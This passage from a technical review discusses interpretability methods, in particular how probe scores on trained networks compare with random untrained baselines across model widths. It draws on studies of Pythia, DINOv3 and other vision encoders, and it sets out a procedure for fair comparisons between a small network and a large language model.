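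Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they used the trained model and several random ones:

- The model at step 0, before training.
- A fully re-randomised model, whose new weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
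- A similar model that kept the trained token embeddings and output weights, and is therefore a kind of block-randomised copy.
- A control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding every time.

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of what activated each one. The model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgements.

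| Model size | Trained and random models |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Random models score relatively low, so there is a visible gap |
| Pythia-6.9B | The scores of trained and random models overlap, well above the noise control |

Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control, which stayed near chance. The explanations therefore became more accurate even in larger random models, which had learned nothing. A researcher who studied only the trained models could have taken the rise as a sign that larger models learn clearer concepts.

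This experiment has no labelled concept and so no supervised probe, but width can affect its results in a similar way. Heap and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many latents as the layer has activations, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. In both, only 32 latents are active at a time. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger autoencoders can be more specific, which makes it easier to judge when they respond. Width, dictionary size and depth increase together, so the results don't show which of them raises the score.

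They did vary the dictionary size separately in Pythia-160M, from 16 to 128 times the width, and reached similar conclusions throughout. The similarity between trained and random models is therefore less likely to depend on a particular dictionary size. This test doesn't show what would happen if the network's width changed and the number of latents stayed the same.

The latents did differ in a way that the scores did not measure. In random models, a typical latent responded to one token or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A latent that responds only to the word "Paris" is easy to explain and may get a high score, but a random network can produce one because each token has its own embedding. Word identity had a similar effect on part-of-speech probes.

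The small gap in large models may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in text are often rare and tied to particular words, while those in chess need not be rare. If so, a large difference between a small game-playing network and an LLM could depend on the data as much as on network size.

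### Selectivity from 768 to 4,096 activations

Control tasks give another way to compare probes across model sizes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (also known as *Echoes of BERT*), Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models in six languages. The models have about 110 million to 8 billion parameters and are up to 4,096 activations wide. The probes predicted a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense.

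| Property | Linear probe accuracy in English | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer | About 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Lexeme | 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, lower in later ones | Near zero |

Li and Subramani averaged the English results over three groups: bidirectional models, left-to-right models below 5 billion parameters, and larger left-to-right models. In all three, selectivity was clearly positive for inflection and close to zero for lexemes. On these averages, selectivity doesn't rise with size the way success on grammaticality does.

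That could mean that width hardly matters for these properties, or that extra width raised accuracy on the real and control tasks by similar amounts. Accuracy on inflection is near its maximum and has little room to rise, whereas control accuracy has plenty. The study doesn't compare the models with untrained copies, so its averages can't separate these explanations.

The near-zero selectivity for lexemes is mostly due to the task. A word's form almost always determines its lexeme, so a probe that recognises the form can memorise the lexeme as easily as a random label. This would be true of a network of any width, trained or not.

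Li and Subramani also probed Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B at checkpoints during training, which keeps width constant. Inflection accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints and rose only slightly afterward, while selectivity rose quickly. Control accuracy must therefore have fallen, so most of the increase in selectivity came from word identity becoming harder to read, as in ELMo.

### Nominal width and usable dimensions

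Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of language-model activations grows less than their width, so doubling a layer's width doesn't necessarily double the information available to a probe.

Li and Subramani counted the principal components needed to account for 90% of the variance in a layer's activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions, each chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible.

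| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 768 | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In the first layer, the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance is between 42% and 60% of the width. Both the width and the number of components roughly double from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL. So fewer dimensions have substantial variance than the width suggests, but in early layers the wider model still has more of them.

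This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because intrinsic dimension also allows for curved shapes. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, but it can bend through hundreds of dimensions. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't necessarily limit how many random labels a probe can fit, though it may matter more for held-out accuracy.

In the middle layers, variance can also be a poor guide to probe accuracy. A single component accounts for at least 90% of the variance in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, which Li and Subramani link to a few extremely large activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the same pattern, and some of its activations reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3. Probes still predict inflection very accurately from these layers, so they must be able to use directions that contribute little to the variance.

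Large outliers can also distort a comparison with an untrained copy of the network, which probably lacks them. The same ridge penalty could leave a probe with more usable dimensions on one network than on the other, even though both have the same width.

### Separating width from other differences

Models of different sizes rarely differ only in width. Qwen3-14B is 40 times as wide as Pythia-14M, but it also has 40 layers instead of 6, a different tokeniser and far more training data. The parameter count reflects some of these differences but not others, so a correlation between parameter count and probe success can't isolate the effect of width.

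Training data can't affect the activations of an untrained copy of a model, except through the choice of tokeniser. If one model was trained on more text than another, that could explain a difference in their gains over the random baseline, but not a difference between the baselines themselves. This problem doesn't arise when comparing the Pythia models, because they were all trained on the same data.

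The tokeniser determines how many pieces a word is split into and how many distinct embeddings the network starts with. If a word has several pieces, the embedding of the last one may represent only an ending such as "-ing", and information about the rest of the word can reach a probe there only through the random layers. The random baseline can therefore differ between model families of the same width. All the Pythia models share one tokeniser.

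**The scale of the initial weights** can matter too. Heap and colleagues found that models re-randomised with the same variance as the trained weights resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 models did. Both kinds of random model had the same width and architecture. Common initialisation rules draw smaller weights for wider layers, so the initial scale often changes with width.

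**Depth** also tends to grow with width, but a few Pythia models have the same number of layers:

| Models | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M, 31M and 70M | 6 | 128, 256 and 512 |
| Pythia-410M and 1.4B | 24 | 1,024 and 2,048 |
| Pythia-2.8B and 6.9B | 32 | 2,560 and 4,096 |

Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B allow the opposite comparison, because both have a width of 2,048 but one has 16 layers and the other has 24. Probes on the step-0 versions of all these models would show roughly how width and depth each affect the random baseline. For the three smallest models, the PolyPythias runs provide ten sets of initial weights at each size. The comparison still wouldn't isolate width perfectly, because the attention heads and the scale of the initial weights also change.

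No published study appears to have varied width alone in untrained language models. The random sentence encoders come closest, with widths from 512 to 24,576, but they used pretrained word embeddings and most were not transformers. The comparison of Pythia-1B with Pythia-6.9B doubles both width and depth, and the sparse autoencoder experiment also changes the dictionary size. A clean test would compare untrained transformers of different widths with the same depth, tokeniser and head size, using a rule that keeps the scale of the activations constant as width increases.

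## Simulated data and vision transformers with known image contents

When a program generates the inputs, researchers know every variable that went into them. They can measure both how much of the variation in a network's activations those variables explain and how accurately a probe can read the variables. Kutluozen and colleagues measured both, first in a small simulation and then on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They also probed untrained copies of one model family at three widths, a comparison that is still missing for language models.

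### Two variables behind 256 cosines

The simulation starts with two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A fixed random map turns them into 256 cosines, and the network receives only the cosines. This map is strongly nonlinear, since a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ explains 24.5% of the variance of the cosines.

Each network has one hidden ReLU layer and an output layer of the same width, which ranges from 4 to 1,024. Kutluozen and colleagues trained some networks to predict z₁ and z₂ through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and left others untrained. They then fitted a ridge probe for z₁ and z₂ on each network's activations.

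The usual R² of such a probe is also called forward R² because it measures how well the activations predict the concept. At widths of about 100 and above, it was close to 1 for both trained and untrained networks, so it no longer distinguished them.

### Predicting activations from concepts

Reverse R² swaps the two sides of the regression. The researcher predicts the list of activations h from the concepts z and computes

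R²_rev = 1 − Σ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

where ĥᵢ is the prediction for input i and h̄ is the mean list of activations. The result is the share of the layer's total variance that a linear function of the concepts explains.

Forward R² can be perfect while reverse R² is tiny. Suppose that k activations are exact copies of k uncorrelated concepts, each with variance 1, and that M others have variance s² and no correlation with the concepts. A probe can read the copies and ignore the rest, so forward R² is 1, but

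R²_rev = k / (k + s²M)

With two concepts, 126 other activations and s² = 1, reverse R² is 2/128, or 1.6%.

Even a perfect layer may be unable to reach a reverse R² of 1. A linear prediction from r independent concepts can vary in at most r directions, and no r directions hold more variance than the top r principal components. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the d principal components in descending order, the ceiling is

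C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Dividing reverse R² by C_r gives the share of the attainable variance that the concepts take up.

Spectral concentration measures whether the concepts lie in the layer's leading directions. The researcher keeps the top k principal components, rescales each to a variance of 1 and computes reverse R² on them. Kutluozen and colleagues set k equal to r. This choice matters because the k rescaled components have a total variance of k, and r concepts can explain at most r of it, so the score cannot exceed r/k. Even for an ideal layer, the score falls as k grows.

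A layer with four activations illustrates all of these measures. Two are z₁ and z₂, rescaled to a variance of 1. The other two are proportional to z₁² and z₂², which are uncorrelated with z₁ and z₂.

| Measure | Squares have variances 0.1 and 0.1 | Squares have variances 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse R² | 2/2.2 = 0.91 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Ceiling C₂ | 2/2.2 = 0.91 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
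| Share of ceiling | 1 | 0.33 |
| Spectral concentration | 1 | 0 |

In the second case, the two leading components are the squares, so the concepts are fully readable but lie entirely outside the directions in which the layer varies most.

The last diagnostic is transfer, which means fitting a probe under one set of conditions and testing it under another. In the simulation, the probe was trained on points within 0.8 of the centre and tested on points farther out.

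### Results of the simulation

At width 1,024, the three kinds of network had the same forward R² but differed on most of the other measures.

| Measure at width 1,024 | Trained with weight decay | Trained without weight decay | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reverse R² | 0.996 | 0.786 | about 0.2 |
| Ceiling C₂ | 0.996 | 0.797 | about 0.25 |
| Spectral concentration | 1.00 | close to 1 | 0.71 |
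| Transfer R² | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.892 |

Weight decay pushed the network towards using nearly all its variance for z₁ and z₂. A variable encoded with little variance needs large readout weights, which weight decay penalises. Without weight decay, the network output z₁ and z₂ just as accurately but used about a fifth of its variance for other things.

The main text gives the untrained network's reverse R² as about 0.2, but a machine-converted copy of the paper's appendix table lists it as 0.780, with a ceiling of 0.757. The table entry is probably a misprint or a conversion error, because reverse R² cannot be clearly above its ceiling and both figures conflict with the rest of the appendix. The untrained network's top two components hold 13.8% and 11.5% of the variance, which puts the ceiling at about 0.25. The part of those components that is linear in z₁ and z₂ makes up 18.1% of the total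 variance, so reverse R² cannot be much lower than that. The main text's value fits between these limits.

Width affects reverse R² and forward R² differently on random networks. Each random unit typically has some variance that is linear in the concepts and some that is not. Adding similar units increases both in proportion, so their ratio should settle at a constant, and the random baseline for reverse R² should barely depend on width. For forward R², however, the probe has more units to combine as width increases.

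Spectral concentration lacks this advantage, at least in the simulation. In untrained networks, it rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.31 at width 64 and 0.71 at width 1,024. A researcher comparing a narrow network with a wide one on this measure alone could again mistake the effect of width for learning.

### Scenes with known positions

For the vision experiments, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each figure moves within its own lane. Each scene exists in two styles, one with a dolphin and a turtle and the other with two horses, with 10,000 images per style. The probes predict 12 numbers, the horizontal position and depth of each figure.

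The main model is DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on unlabelled images. The probes usually read the final activations of the CLS token, an extra token that summarises the image. At width 768, the pretrained model reached an average forward R² of 0.88, while an untrained copy reached 0.33. Training seemed to matter most for small objects. The untrained copy scored 0.41 on people and 0.17 on animals, while the pretrained model did about equally well on both.

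These scores came from the fixed ridge penalty described earlier, which shrinks the contribution of low-variance activations. The untrained encoders' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than those of the pretrained encoders, so the penalty was effectively stronger for them by roughly the same factor. With a cross-validated penalty, the untrained score doubled to 0.66, while the pretrained score rose only to 0.91. The gain over random fell from 0.55 to 0.25, so more than half of the original gain came from the fixed penalty. The animals remained much harder to decode from the untrained copy. Reverse R² changed by at most 0.004 in any condition, probably because its regression has only 12 inputs regardless of layer width.

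### Random baselines at three widths

The next table gives forward and reverse R² for seven image encoders and one untrained copy of each. Penalties are chosen by cross-validation, and each R² is averaged over the two styles. DINOv2 is an earlier version of DINOv3. DeiT was trained to classify images, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions. ResNet-50 is the only convolutional network.

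| Encoder | Width | Forward R², untrained | Forward R², pretrained | Reverse R², untrained | Reverse R², pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 384 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.023 | 0.257 |
| DINOv3 base | 768 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.023 | 0.188 |
| DINOv3 large | 1,024 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.024 | 0.169 |
| DINOv2 base | 768 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.028 | 0.224 |
| DeiT base | 768 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.020 | 0.186 |
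| CLIP base | 768 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.020 | 0.174 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.220 | 0.325 |

From the small to the large DINOv3, the pretrained score rose by 0.06 (from 0.855 to 0.914) but the untrained score rose by 0.29, so the gain over random fell from 0.41 to 0.17. The small model therefore ranks higher by gain, though someone who looked only at the pretrained models would conclude that the large one had learned slightly more about position.

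The gain falls partly because a score can't exceed 1, so a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. Training recovered about 74% of the variance that the untrained copy missed in the small and base models, and about 67% in the large one. By that measure, the three models benefited almost equally. Neither the gain nor this share supports the idea that the larger model benefited more from training.

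Comparing the small and base models isolates width better than comparing base and large, because small and base both have 12 layers while large has 24. Doubling the width from small to base raised the random baseline by 0.21. Each figure comes from a single set of random weights, so part of the increase could be chance.

Width is only one influence on an untrained model's score. The untrained copies of the four 768-wide models scored from 0.45 to 0.66, and CLIP's did no better than that of a DINOv3 half as wide. The untrained ResNet-50 scored higher than its trained version. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their main counts because its untrained copy keeps default normalisation statistics.

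The untrained DINOv3 copies' reverse R² stayed between 0.023 and 0.024 at all three widths, as expected from the argument about proportional growth. All the pretrained transformers scored at least six times as high as their untrained copies. Within DINOv3, the pretrained value fell with size, from 0.257 to 0.169, even though forward R² rose. Position is slightly easier to read from the larger model but accounts for a smaller share of its variance. A general-purpose model has many other things to represent, so this decline is not a defect.

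Spectral concentration followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.03 before training to 0.26 after training in the base model. The top 17 components of the pretrained model held 90% of the variance that position could predict, compared with the top 55 to 59 in five untrained copies.

### A baseline from raw pixels

Kutluozen and colleagues also computed these measures on the images themselves, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values). On SVG-World, the probe reached a forward R² of 0.995, higher than on any of the encoders. Each figure stays in its own lane, so a weighted sum of pixels can apparently locate it almost perfectly. A high forward R² on a pretrained encoder is therefore weak evidence that the encoder computed the figures' positions.

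The reverse R² was 0.166 for the pixels, or 42% of their ceiling, and 0.188 for the pretrained base model, or 31% of its ceiling. Position therefore accounts for about as much of the variance in the pretrained encoder as in the image, and far less in the untrained encoder. Much of the eightfold difference between the two encoders may arise because random layers obscure position with other variation and training avoids this. In the place probes on Pythia-160M, random blocks similarly made location harder to read than it was in the token embeddings.

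The pixel comparison is limited too, because pixels give the probe four times as many inputs as the base model does, and their forward score might be lower at equal width. The small DINOv3's reverse R² of 0.257 is also clearly above the pixels'.

### Transfer between visual styles

To test transfer, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes on one style of SVG-World and evaluated them on the other. They centred the activations separately for each style. They scored the probes by the correlation between predicted and true positions, because activation scale differs between styles, which makes an uncorrected R² meaningless.

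For the base DINOv3, the correlation across styles was 0.10 before training and 0.46 after. Kutluozen and colleagues consider the stability of this difference across styles their strongest sign of learned structure. Not every model showed such a gain from training. The untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the pretrained one (0.31 against 0.34), and the untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the pretrained one (0.46 against 0.27).

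Results on SVG-Faces, an earlier set of drawings that each contain one smiley face, show how much transfer depends on the concept. On ordinary test images, probes on the untrained DINOv3 predicted the face's position, size and skin colour about as well as probes on the pretrained model, with an R² above 0.85. When the probes had to transfer to faces larger or smaller than any in their training set, R² for face size was 0.96 on the pretrained model and 0.20 on the untrained one. For skin saturation, however, probes did better on the untrained network in every test.

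The untrained network failed almost completely on the eyes and mouth, with an R² of at most 0.23 for their shape and for eye colour, while the pretrained model reached 0.67 to 0.99. As with people and animals, random features preserve properties that affect many pixels and lose small details.

### Where the diagnostics fail

Reverse R² is a poor guide when the concepts already dominate the image. Kutluozen and colleagues tested three standard image sets with known contents, dSprites (a simple shape on a plain background), 3D Shapes (one object in a coloured room) and MPI3D (an object on a robot arm). They also used CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is smiling. The table shows results for the base DINOv3 model.

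| Images | Forward R², untrained | Forward R², pretrained | Reverse R², untrained | Reverse R², pretrained | Share of ceiling, untrained | Share of ceiling, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| MPI3D | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

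On dSprites, the untrained network had almost seven times the reverse R² of the pretrained one, although a probe could recover much less information from it. The untrained network's activations varied in only about two directions, by the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², and most of that variation followed simple properties of the shape. A random network whose activations stay close to its input can therefore have a high reverse R² when the input itself does. On 3D Shapes, raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84.

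Dividing by the ceiling doesn't fix the problem on dSprites or 3D Shapes, but it reverses the order on MPI3D. The result can also depend on how the researcher codes the concepts, for example whether an angle enters as one number or as a sine and a cosine. On 3D Shapes, the difference between pretrained and untrained DINOv3 changed from −0.559 with sines and cosines to +0.075 with plain numbers. The difference kept its sign across three codings in only four of six pairings of a transformer with an image set.

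Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained encoders fall between a random feature map and a model whose main directions are the concepts. The evidence from SVG-World and CelebA supports this, and the CelebA result is particularly useful because its images were not made to match the probe's variables. But a low reverse R² is weak evidence by itself that a concept doesn't matter to a network, since a concept can matter without taking up much variance. These measures therefore supplement forward R² and its random baseline rather than replace them.

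### Decoders that rebuild a layer's input

The penalty on the DINOv3 probes changed the gain over random by 0.30. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the results depended much less on the fitting method when the target was the layer's own input. A convolutional layer reads its input one small patch at a time. The researchers trained a decoder to rebuild the patch from the layer's output and measured the share of the patch's variance it recovered.

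They tested nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and four trained on smaller images. Their random baseline replaces only the weights of the layer under study. The patches still come from the trained network, so the baseline isolates the effect of training on that layer.

In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained layers preserved less of their input than random ones on average. The mean difference (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18. Sparser activity in the trained layers is one likely cause. When Spiridonov and colleagues gave random units the same firing rates as the trained units, recoverability fell in all 13 networks. A classifier doesn't need to keep every detail of a patch, so a negative difference is compatible with useful learning.

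Spiridonov and colleagues then compared the linear decoder with larger ones on four layers in each of five networks. The larger decoders added a hidden layer up to 16 times as wide as the decoded layer's output. The trained-minus-random difference kept its sign in 18 of the 20 layers, with a median change of 0.010 and a maximum of 0.061. The raw scores were less stable, because larger decoders kept recovering more wherever the layer was a real bottleneck.

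A change of 0.010 is small compared with AlexNet's difference, but the mean difference was no larger than 0.010 in five of the nine ImageNet networks. Spiridonov and colleagues treat effects below about 0.01 as too small to distinguish from the effect of decoder choice.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with DINOv3 is that the linear decoder here is ordinary least squares. Its predictions don't change when the activations are rescaled, so low variance in the random layer doesn't reduce its accuracy. It was also trained on 40,000 patches, probably enough to make a regularization penalty unnecessary.

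The experiment also gives a measure of when a layer is wide enough. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the principal components that hold 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches and divided this number by the layer's width. When the ratio was below 1, nearly all the input was recoverable. Four layers of ResNet-50 had the same width and nominal input size, but the decoder recovered 85% of the variance in the layer with a ratio of 3.5 and only 38% to 52% in the other three, where the ratio was about 7. Width therefore has to be judged against the variation in the data, as the theorem on intrinsic dimension suggested.

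### Wider untrained networks and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists face the same question when they use a network's activations to predict brain responses to images. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner tested untrained networks of different designs and widths on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. Convolutional networks predicted the responses better as they gained channels, if pooling also reduced spatial detail. The best ones predicted them almost as well as a classic pretrained network.

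Widening other architectures by the same amount had relatively little effect. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that widening also stopped helping the convolutional networks once the researchers removed the ReLU function, and helped less once they destroyed the local arrangement of the image. The first result is expected from random-feature theory, since extra linear units add nothing new. The second suggests that random features are most useful when the architecture suits the input. The rise in DINOv3's untrained scores shows that width can still help a transformer, at least with large and simple properties of an image.

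Later work casts some doubt on how well untrained networks match V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, Leutenegger (2026) re-examined his earlier finding that an untrained network beat a trained one. He fitted ridge regressions from the networks' activations to two collections of brain scans, one with three participants and one with eight. The trained network did better on both, whether the regression used 32 activations or as many as 2,048.

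The untrained network's lead had come from a different method, which checks whether pairs of images that produce similar activations also produce similar brain responses. The lead, which was 0.116 in the larger collection, depended on leaving in a pattern of brain activity common to all the images. With the standard normalisation, the untrained network led in none of 28 versions of the analysis. Leutenegger's convolutional networks had only 32 channels in the relevant layer, so the study doesn't test whether much wider untrained networks would do better.

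Leutenegger also tried a baseline that used no network, only the brightness and contrast in different parts of the image. It predicted the V1 responses better than every network did, trained or untrained, with one sixteenth as many inputs.

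## How to compare a small algorithmic network with a large language model

To compare what training did in a small algorithmic network and in an LLM, a researcher needs a separate random baseline for each, because width, architecture, input and fitting method all affect the baseline. A good procedure holds as many of these factors constant as possible and measures the effect of the rest.

### Choose one concept for both networks

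The probe on the small network and the probe on the LLM should predict the same property from the same inputs. Addition suits this well because a researcher can give the small network pairs of numbers as tokens, give the LLM the same pairs as text ("47 + 88 ="), and label both with one program. Both probes read the last position before the answer and use the same split of pairs into training and test sets.

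Without a shared set of labels, the labelling can matter more than the networks, as it did when researchers recoded the Othello board.

An LLM also has more layers to choose from. If the scores of 36 layers varied independently and only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best would be about two points above the average. A one-layer network cannot have this advantage. To avoid giving it to the LLM, the researcher can choose the layer on validation data, score it on separate test data, and do the same for the untrained copies.

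### Build untrained copies of each network

The equal-dimension rule from *No Training Required* applies to each network separately. For example, a small network of width 128 needs untrained copies of width 128, and an LLM of width 4,096 needs untrained copies of width 4,096. Each copy should also have the same architecture and initialisation rule as its trained network.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows why probe scores should be compared with those from an untrained network. The study fitted linear probes to a network that designs molecules, using 32,054 molecules. On drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Scores for the two networks differed by at most 0.036 on any property, and the untrained copy scored slightly better on molecular size and weight. The study therefore attributes the probe scores to the architecture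 and input format rather than to chemical knowledge gained in training.

Block-randomised copies are worth adding because the small network learned its number embeddings from addition alone, while the LLM learned its own from all kinds of text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint. Each comparison isolates a different part of what training contributed.

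### Tune the penalty for every representation

With DINOv3, a fixed ridge penalty more than doubled the apparent gain over a random network. The researcher should therefore choose the penalty by cross-validation for every layer of every network, including each random copy. They should try penalties spanning several powers of ten and widen the range if the best value lies at either end. The probe type and data split should stay the same throughout.

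### Draw several random copies

If the scores of random copies have a standard deviation of s, the average score of B copies has a standard error of s/√B. With s = 0.02, the standard error is 0.02 for one copy and about 0.006 for ten. Ten copies may be enough to estimate the baseline, but the significance test used on BERT and Pythia needs at least 19 to reach p = 0.05.

The trained score also varies from one training run to another. A researcher can retrain a small network many times, but usually has only one trained version of an LLM. The spread in scores among the LLM's untrained copies does not show how much its trained score would change in a second run. PolyPythias provides repeated training runs that allow a direct check, but only for models up to 410 million parameters.

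### Report three scores side by side

The researcher should report the trained score, the random baseline and the shuffled-label score for each network. The shuffled-label score is usually near chance but worth measuring. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used probes to test whether video-language models encode that they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. One probe scored 0.827 on a measure for which guessing gives 0.5. The shuffled-label control scored 0.578, so the paper uses that as the baseline rather than 0.5.

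The same paper warns against controls that cannot fail. Before the first layer, the last position holds the same token whether or not the model has seen enough, so a probe there must score exactly 0.5. This score can confirm that the code works, but it is not evidence about the model.

Spiridonov and colleagues ran a shuffled control for each layer they studied. In layers that compressed their input, the shuffled score rose as they made the decoder larger. A researcher who changes the probe therefore needs to rerun this control too.

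For an LLM, a probe trained on the text alone is a useful fourth comparison. He et al. fitted one to the tokens of each prompt to test whether surface features were enough.

### An invented comparison

Suppose that the researcher follows these steps for a concept with two equally common classes and gets the scores in the first three rows:

| | Small network | LLM | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.99 | 0.96 | Small network |
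| Random baseline | 0.93 | 0.78 | Small network |
| Shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
| Gain over random | 0.06 | 0.18 | LLM |
| Share of remaining error removed | 0.86 | 0.82 | Small network |
| Gain in log-odds | 2.01 | 1.91 | Small network |

The small network has the higher random baseline here even though it is narrower. This can happen if its inputs are few and simple, because the baseline depends on more than width.

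Let S be the trained score and B the random baseline. The share of remaining error removed is

(S − B) / (1 − B)

Probes on untrained copies of the small network are wrong on 7% of the test inputs, and probes on the trained network are wrong on 1%, so training reduced the error rate by about 86%. In the LLM, training reduced it from 22% to 4%, or by about 82%.

The odds of a correct answer are S/(1 − S), and the gain in log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and random odds. It equals

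ln(S/B) + ln((1 − B)/(1 − S))

The second term depends only on the error rates, and it is much larger than the first when both scores are high. It is 1.95 for the small network and 1.70 for the LLM, while the first terms are 0.06 and 0.21. This is why the small network ranks higher on log-odds, as it does on the share of error removed.

### What each scale assumes

**The gain over random** weights each point of accuracy equally, wherever it falls on the scale. The small network could not have matched the LLM on this measure, because its untrained copies already scored within 0.07 of the maximum.

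**The share of error removed** is the same for a fall in errors from 22% to 11% as for one from 2% to 1%. It also assumes a perfect score is possible, which is reasonable for sums labelled by a program, but human annotators make mistakes. If 3% of the LLM's labels were wrong in a way that no probe could predict, no probe could score above 0.97. Training would then have removed 0.18 of the 0.19 in error that could be removed, or 95%, and the LLM would rank above the small network on this measure.

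On a **log-odds** scale, multiplying the odds by the same factor always counts as the same gain, so a rise in accuracy from 0.50 to 0.90 counts the same as one from 0.90 to 0.988. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they are very sensitive to a few errors when accuracy is close to 1.

With 1,000 test inputs, a score of 0.99 means ten errors. One more error would erase the small network's lead in log-odds, and three more would put it behind on the share of error removed. The number of errors has a standard error of about three, so neither lead is reliable.

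No scale for comparing the networks is neutral, because they had different baseline scores and one was already close to the maximum. If the ranking depends on the scale, the researcher should report all the scores without ranking the networks. A harder test will be more informative than another formula for comparing the scores.

Probes on small networks can reach nearly perfect accuracy. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for linear probes on a board-game network of width 512. A more structured probe with 58% as many parameters was also nearly perfect, so accuracy was of little use for telling the two apart.

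### Reducing both networks to the same dimension

The researcher can also give both probes the same number of inputs, such as 64, by keeping the top 64 principal components, projecting the activations onto 64 random directions, or picking 64 units. This removes the difference in probe size, but it can discard much more information about the concept from one network than from the other.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five LLMs, with widths from 1,536 to 4,096, for the factors people consider when they assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally. As a control, they used a random matrix to project the activations to 64 dimensions and fitted the same kind of probe. The full-width probes generally did better. The projection keeps part of the original information, so Yu and colleagues call the control a comparison with compressed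 activations rather than a chance baseline.

A simple calculation shows why the loss depends on width. Suppose that activations in each class follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. A projection from d dimensions to k random ones keeps, on average, k/d of the squared distance between the class averages. The best linear probe's accuracy is then about

Φ(m√(k/d))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is half the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations. If the full-width probe scores 99% on both networks, m is 2.33.

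| Width | Share of squared distance kept by 64 dimensions | Accuracy at full width | Accuracy after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1/2 | 99% | about 95% |
| 4,096 | 1/64 | 99% | about 61% |

The concept was equally readable from both networks, but the projection makes the wider one look far worse. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the projection may lose much less in practice. Picking 64 units at random has a similar problem if the concept is spread over many units. If only a few units carry it, the result depends on whether the sample includes them.

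For numerical stability and consistent comparisons, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trains most of its probes on the top 64 principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. These probes give zero weight to every direction outside those components.

Probing only the top 64 principal components is a problem if the concept lies in a low-variance direction. Suppose 100 directions each have a variance of 1, and the concept alone determines the activations along another direction with a variance of 0.5. A full-width probe can decode the concept perfectly, but the top 64 components exclude that direction, so a probe on them scores at chance.

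Keeping a fixed share of the variance instead of a fixed number of components does not solve this. A single component dominates the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, so keeping 90% of the variance would reduce its 4,096 activations to one number. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joined the activations from three token positions into 10,752 features and kept 128 components, which held only 52.7% of the variance in one layer.

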